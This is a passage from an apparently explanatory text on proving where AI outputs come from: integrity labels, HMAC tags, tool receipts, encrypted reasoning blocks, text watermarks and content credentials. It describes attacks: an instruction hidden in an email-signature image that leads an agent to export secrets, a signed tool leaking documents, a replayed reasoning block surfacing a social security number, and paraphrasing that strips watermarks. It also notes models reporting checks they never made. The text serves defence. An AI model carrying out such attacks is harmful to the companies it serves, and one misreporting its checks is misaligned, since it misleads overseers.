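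Suppose the clerk saves the assistant's summary of the invoice, output (a), on the company's shared drive. Months later a colleague asks which account the caterer uses. The assistant finds the summary and answers 7731, citing a company document. If everything on the shared drive counted as trusted, that answer would be labeled T.

The same thing happens on the public web. Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, with articles written by its Grok model. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, had cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to just over a dozen test questions. Readers take a citation as a sign that an answer rests on something outside the model, but these citations led to another model's output. The test was too small to show how often this happens in ordinary use.

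Copying also makes one source look like several. Some of Grokipedia's early articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, so an answer that cites both may have only one source. For its own documents, a company can check this with the input_ids column. Two documents d₁ and d₂ can confirm each other only if

sources(d₁) ∩ sources(d₂) = ∅,

where sources(d) is everything in the chain of inputs behind d. The saved summary and the database row agree on 7731, but both trace back to doc-512, so their agreement is worth nothing. Web pages come without such a record, and the most a company can usually do is to label a whole site.

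The search index therefore needs the same columns as the invoice table, and the application should join the label of each document it retrieves into the label of the answer. If a summary has a human-written original, the search can return the original instead. A recall also has to cover the index, because search systems usually keep their own copy of each document, and the forged account number would stay there after the company had corrected every table.

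## Proving where an output came from: signatures, watermarks and disclosure labels

A label in a database protects the payment call only while nobody can change the label. The company can restrict who writes to the label column in its own database, but when a row goes to another program, another company or a public website, anyone who handles it on the way can alter or omit the label.

### Codes and signatures

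A *message authentication code* is a short tag that a program computes from a message m and a secret key k. The most common kind is called HMAC:

σ = HMAC_k(m).

The receiver has the same key, recomputes the tag and compares it with the one received. A match proves that someone with the key made a tag for exactly these bytes. Anyone who can check a tag can also create one, so these codes suit programs that one company runs. A *digital signature* uses a private key for signing and a public key for checking, so strangers can check a signature but can't create one.

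The company could compute a tag over "account 7731, label U, from doc-512". If someone changes the U to T in transit, the check fails. If they remove the tag, the receiving program should treat the record as U.

A valid signature doesn't show whether the signed item is safe or correct. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a properly signed tool that extracts text from scanned documents. The tool kept documents from earlier calls and slipped them into later requests to a server it was allowed to contact. A defence that restricts where tools may connect missed this in every trial.

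The model must never have access to the signing key, or it could sign its own claims. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) sorts text into seven classes by origin, such as "confirmed by the user" and "verified by a tool". Its public interface provides no way to sign text in two of these classes, model prose and untrusted tool text. A model can still write "finance staff confirmed this account", but it can't give that sentence the signature of a real confirmation.

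### A genuine label on the wrong request

*Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack that hides an instruction in the logo of an email signature. A scanner that looks for suspicious text misses the instruction because it is in an image. When one of an agent's tools decodes the image, the instruction becomes text, and other agents may then treat it as ordinary output from another agent.

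Their defence, decode-time provenance binding, runs in the software that carries out all tool calls. The agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, so Yocam and colleagues call this software the MCP layer. Each time a tool t returns some data p, the layer does the following:

1. It looks up in its own records which earlier results the tool used.
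2. It sets the label τ to U if t is on a list of decoding tools or if any of those earlier results was U. Otherwise τ is T.
3. It computes the tag σ = HMAC_k(p ‖ t ‖ τ ‖ π ‖ δ), where π describes how the data arose, δ lists the inputs and ‖ means "followed by".
4. It saves the record in a ledger that agents can't edit. If τ is U, it also marks the agent's context as tainted.

When an agent requests a consequential tool, the layer traces the arguments back through the ledger. It blocks the call if a tag is wrong, an input is missing from the ledger or anything in the chain is U. It also blocks the call if the context is tainted and nobody has cleared the item responsible.

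That last check stops an attack in which every label is genuine. In the test, a hijacked agent followed a hidden instruction and tried to export the company's secrets. It had earlier read a harmless configuration file and held a valid T label for the result. It presented that label with its request and left out the text decoded from the image. A checker that examined only the presented label allowed the export. The layer blocked it because its ledger showed that the decoded text had entered the agent's context.

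The same trick is possible with the invoice. An agent could present the vendor record's genuine label for 4402 while requesting a second payment of $1,840 whose only source was a line in the invoice.

Yocam and colleagues tested 24 attacks, combining three ways of hiding text in an image with eight ways of disguising the wording. All 24 worked on the undefended system and 15 got past each of two text scanners, but none got past the binding. Ordinary label tracking without cryptography also stopped all 24, so the tags added no protection within one trusted system. They were needed when a label passed through a hijacked agent to a checker elsewhere that had no access to the ledger. Without the tags, that checker accepted a forged T. Making and checking a tag took about 17 microseconds, or 0.16% of the time for one decoding call.

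The perfect score mainly confirms that the program follows its rules, since the decision to block does not depend on the model or on the wording of the attack. Four assumptions matter more:

- The key never leaves the layer.
- The list of decoding tools is complete.
- Every consequential call goes through the layer.
- The layer records everything that enters each agent's context, including messages from other agents.

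The second assumption is the weakest. When the team left a decoder off the list, the decoder's output got a T label and the attack worked. The published rule would also give T to the plain text of the caterer's email, because an ordinary mail reader decodes nothing. A company would do better to list the tools whose output may be T and withhold the label from all others.

One of the team's legitimate tasks was an authorised payment that used an invoice number read from an image. The layer blocked the payment until an audited step marked that number as trusted. Marking untrusted data as trusted is called endorsement, and no tag can make it safe.

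### Receipts for tool calls and model calls

A model sometimes reports a check it never made. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes a way to catch this, in which the program that runs the tools writes a receipt for each call. The receipt includes an HMAC over an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, and the time. The model can't forge a receipt because it doesn't have the key. If the assistant tells the clerk that it looked up the caterer in the vendor record, another program can check for the receipt.

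The receipts also include a count of the results and a few extracted facts, for quick checks. The published HMAC formula doesn't cover these fields, so a program that relies on them should recompute them from the output.

Somebody might also delete a receipt. *Epistemic Guard* stores receipts in a Merkle tree, which hashes records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. Changing or removing any receipt changes that final hash, so an auditor can detect tampering by comparing it with an earlier copy. Proving that one receipt is among a million takes about 20 hashes, because log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20.

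*AEX* (2026) applies the idea to hosted models. A trusted issuer signs a statement that ties a particular request to a particular output, so a customer can detect a reseller that changed the answer on the way. According to *AEX*, a valid signature doesn't prove that the output is true, that the host added no hidden prompt or that any particular weights produced the output, so a customer still can't rule out a substituted model.

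### Reasoning blocks that developers must return

Providers that keep a model's reasoning private can give the application an encrypted copy. The application sends this copy back with the rest of the conversation so the model can use it in later turns. OpenAI's developer reference *websocket events* describes this option for conversations that OpenAI doesn't store. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, Claude's encrypted copy is in a field called "signature", which the provider uses to verify that Claude generated the reasoning.

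An outsider can't use that field to verify anything. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes it as assuring the provider that its own material came back unaltered. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), written by a cryptographer, reports tests of the field and concludes that it contains encrypted data the provider can check for tampering, not an actual signature.

In the same tests, published in May, OpenAI and Anthropic rejected any altered block but accepted unaltered blocks in the wrong place, even in a conversation under a different account. The misplaced blocks usually had no visible effect. But in one case a model had reasoned about a social security number, and when the cryptographer replayed that reasoning block under a new account, GPT-5.5 produced the number without being asked for it.

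In terms of integrity, this is another genuine item in the wrong context. If the model wrote the reasoning after reading the caterer's invoice, the block should keep its U label in the new conversation.

Anthropic's API now checks whether a block comes back with the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages, according to the help article *Preserved thinking*. The check applies to every account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies to accounts created since August 31, 2026. If something has changed, the API returns an error or, if the developer prefers, drops the block and reports the removal. Several models also ignore blocks from unrelated accounts. Anthropic mainly wants to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models, but the check also catches some forged histories.

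The check covers only what comes before a block, so it misses a false assistant message that a visitor adds after the last block.

According to the accompanying developer documentation, a developer who finds a hostile document in a conversation should delete it and every reasoning block after the point where it first appeared, because the model's later reasoning may still reflect the document.

Google's check is looser. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, Gemini 3 requires a valid signature on tool calls in the current turn but doesn't check earlier turns or enforce signatures on ordinary text. Google also publishes two placeholder values that developers can use to skip the check when they need to include tool calls that Gemini didn't make. A conversation that passes may therefore contain tool calls from another source.

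### Watermarks in the choice of words

Signatures and receipts are separate from the text, so they disappear when someone copies only the words. A *statistical watermark* is a pattern in the words themselves. The best-known system for text is Google's SynthID-Text, which *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* introduced in 2024. It changes how the model picks each token:

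1. A secret key and the preceding tokens, usually four, produce a random-looking seed.
2. The seed gives every possible next token a score.
3. The system draws several candidates using the model's own probabilities, then runs a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins each match. The model writes the winner.

A detector with the key recomputes the scores. In watermarked text they are higher on average than chance would produce.

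A simplified version with one match per token shows which texts can carry a watermark. Let each score be 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the two candidates are different tokens, the winner scores 1 three-quarters of the time. If they are the same token, there is nothing to choose between and the winner scores 1 half the time. Let q be the chance that they are the same. After n tokens, the expected score is above chance by this many standard deviations:

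z = (1 − q)√n / 2.

With q = 0.5, z is 2.5 for a text of 100 tokens and 5 for one of 400. But when a model copies an account number from an invoice, only one digit is plausible at each step, so q is close to 1 and z is close to 0. A yes/no answer is too short to show a pattern. The summary (a) could carry a detectable watermark if it were long enough, but the outputs that can release money, (b) and (c), could not.

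The watermark has little effect on ordinary use. *Watermarking* (2026) reports that Google's evaluation included about 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant drop in user feedback.

Light editing weakens the watermark without removing it. A token's score depends on the four tokens before it, so the score survives only if all five remain unchanged and in sequence. If an editor changes 15% of tokens at random, about 0.85⁵ = 44% of the scores survive, which is enough to detect the watermark in a long text. *ByteMark* (2026) tested SynthID-Text after deleting 15% of words or inserting 15% extra tokens. The detector still ranked a random watermarked text above a random human-written one more than 95% of the time.

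Paraphrasing does far more damage. If it changes half the tokens, only about 3% of the scores remain intact. *SAMark* (2026) measured the effect by having GPT-4.1-mini rewrite watermarked texts from a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. The table shows the share of rewritten texts each detector still recognised when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. BookSum and C4 are standard collections of text.

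| Watermark and collection | Unedited | Paraphrased | Paraphrased to avoid the original wording | Translated and translated back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text, BookSum | 99.8% | 23.8% | 10.4% | 12.6% |
| SynthID-Text, C4 | 99.2% | 44.1% | 25.1% | 44.1% |
| SAMark, BookSum | 98.0% | 90.5% | 88.1% | 87.1% |
| SAMark, C4 | 94.5% | 78.6% | 76.8% | 84.2% |

SAMark survives better because it marks the meaning of whole sentences. For each sentence, the model writes 64 candidates, and the system picks one whose meaning fits a secret pattern. This takes much more computation than SynthID-Text, which adds almost none to text generation.

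Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, got much worse results from an open-source version of SynthID-Text. The detector missed 24 of 30 watermarked texts before anyone had edited them. Of 59 paraphrases of texts it had recognised, 58 lost the watermark. It also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%) as machine-written. The test was small, and the 59 paraphrases came from at most six original texts. The 24 misses also fell in the detector's "uncertain" band, so a different threshold might have caught many of them. But the results show that a company can't assume a published detection rate will hold for its own settings.

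A watermark could in principle carry a message, such as the label U. *Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) tested several schemes that hide 32 bits in a text. After edits to 10% of the words, none of the schemes could recover the whole message. An attacker could therefore remove a label with a quick rewrite, and a colleague tidying the text could remove it by accident.

### Content credentials

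For images, video and other files, the main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose backers include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the program or camera that makes a file attaches a *manifest*, a set of statements about the file's origin, edits and any use of AI. It then signs the manifest and ties it to the file's contents. Leica sold the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, and some image generators now attach manifests to their output.

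A valid manifest proves less than many people assume. The standard was not designed to establish that a picture is authentic. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) finds only two security claims in the specification: that software can detect changes to the credentials, and that it can detect changes to the parts of the file outside an "exclusion range."

Manifests are also easy to lose, because screenshots and most upload systems remove them. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) adds that anyone can paste the credentials logo onto a picture that has none. It suggests adding a watermark that points to the full credentials, since watermarks survive more kinds of processing. A company that sends the invoice summary as a signed PDF has a similar problem, because a clerk who copies a paragraph into an email doesn't copy the signature with it.

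### Whether AI-made content should carry a mark

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 942 both require machine-readable disclosure of AI-generated content, according to *AI Identity* (2026). As quoted by Tamim and Khan, the EU law requires marks that are reliable and robust "as far as this is technically feasible", while the California law requires a disclosure that is "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove".

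The EU's qualification matters for text because watermarks that survive paraphrasing still take substantial resources. *Watermarking* proposes that auditors of Article 50 set separate limits for two errors: attributing a text to a model that didn't write it, and clearing a text that the model did write. A single accuracy figure could hide a high rate of either error.

The main objection to mandatory marks is that people with something to hide will remove them. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that to deter removal, a checker would have to treat a missing mark as suspicious. Human-made content would then need marks too, and software that preserves and reads them would have to be widely available. A company can easily enforce a rule that unmarked data is U within its own systems, but on the open web that rule would make nearly everything people have written suspect.

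Marks are probably still worth having where adding them takes little effort, because honest publishers will leave them in place. But even a perfect mark would not be enough for a program to decide whether to rely on the content. It would show whether an AI or a person produced the content, but not who influenced the AI or which person wrote it.

| | Trusted (T) | Untrusted (U) |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote it | Finance staff's entry in the vendor record | The caterer's email |
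| A model wrote it | A summary of the purchase order | A summary of the emailed invoice |

A program that rejected everything marked as AI-generated would throw away the useful summary of the purchase order and accept an email that a thief may have typed by hand.

Suppose the assistant reads the emailed invoice and requests a payment to account 7731. The model's host signs the response, and the company's software signs the request and writes a receipt. The signatures are all valid, and together they prove that this model, given this request, produced the account number 7731 and that nobody changed it afterwards. If a thief wrote the invoice, the signatures are still valid, but the account number is the thief's. The payment call can reject it only if the signed record also contains the label U, and that label has to come from what the model read.

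### Uses for marks of origin

Signed receipts help investigators most. Wang and colleagues recommend linking each tool call's sources, arguments and outputs, and whatever later used those outputs, in one chain. After a payment to 7731, investigators could use the chain to trace the payment call back to the database row and then to the email. Signing the receipts stops a hijacked agent, or an employee trying to hide something, from rewriting the chain before anyone reads it.

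Watermarks can help keep machine-written text out of training data. Suppose a company collects 100,000 documents, of which 20,000 have a watermark that it can detect. At the SynthID-Text rates for unedited C4 text, a filter would remove 19,840 of them and wrongly discard about 800 of the other 80,000. Losing 800 documents does little harm, but the same error rate would be unacceptable if the filter were used to accuse people of passing off machine text as their own. If somebody had paraphrased all the marked documents, the filter would catch only about 5,000. For text from its own assistant, the company should use the record of which model wrote each row instead of a watermark.

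Codes can also reveal a changed conversation history. If a supplier's browser has to store the conversation, the company's server can give each message mᵢ a tag that depends on the one before:

tᵢ = HMAC_k(s ‖ i ‖ tᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ),

where s identifies the session, i is the message's position, and mᵢ includes the role and the integrity label. The supplier can't add, alter or reorder messages without breaking the chain. They could still send back an older, shorter version of the conversation, so the server has to remember the latest position. If the supplier simply types that account 7731 has passed every check, the server will tag the message like any other, as a statement from the supplier with the label U.
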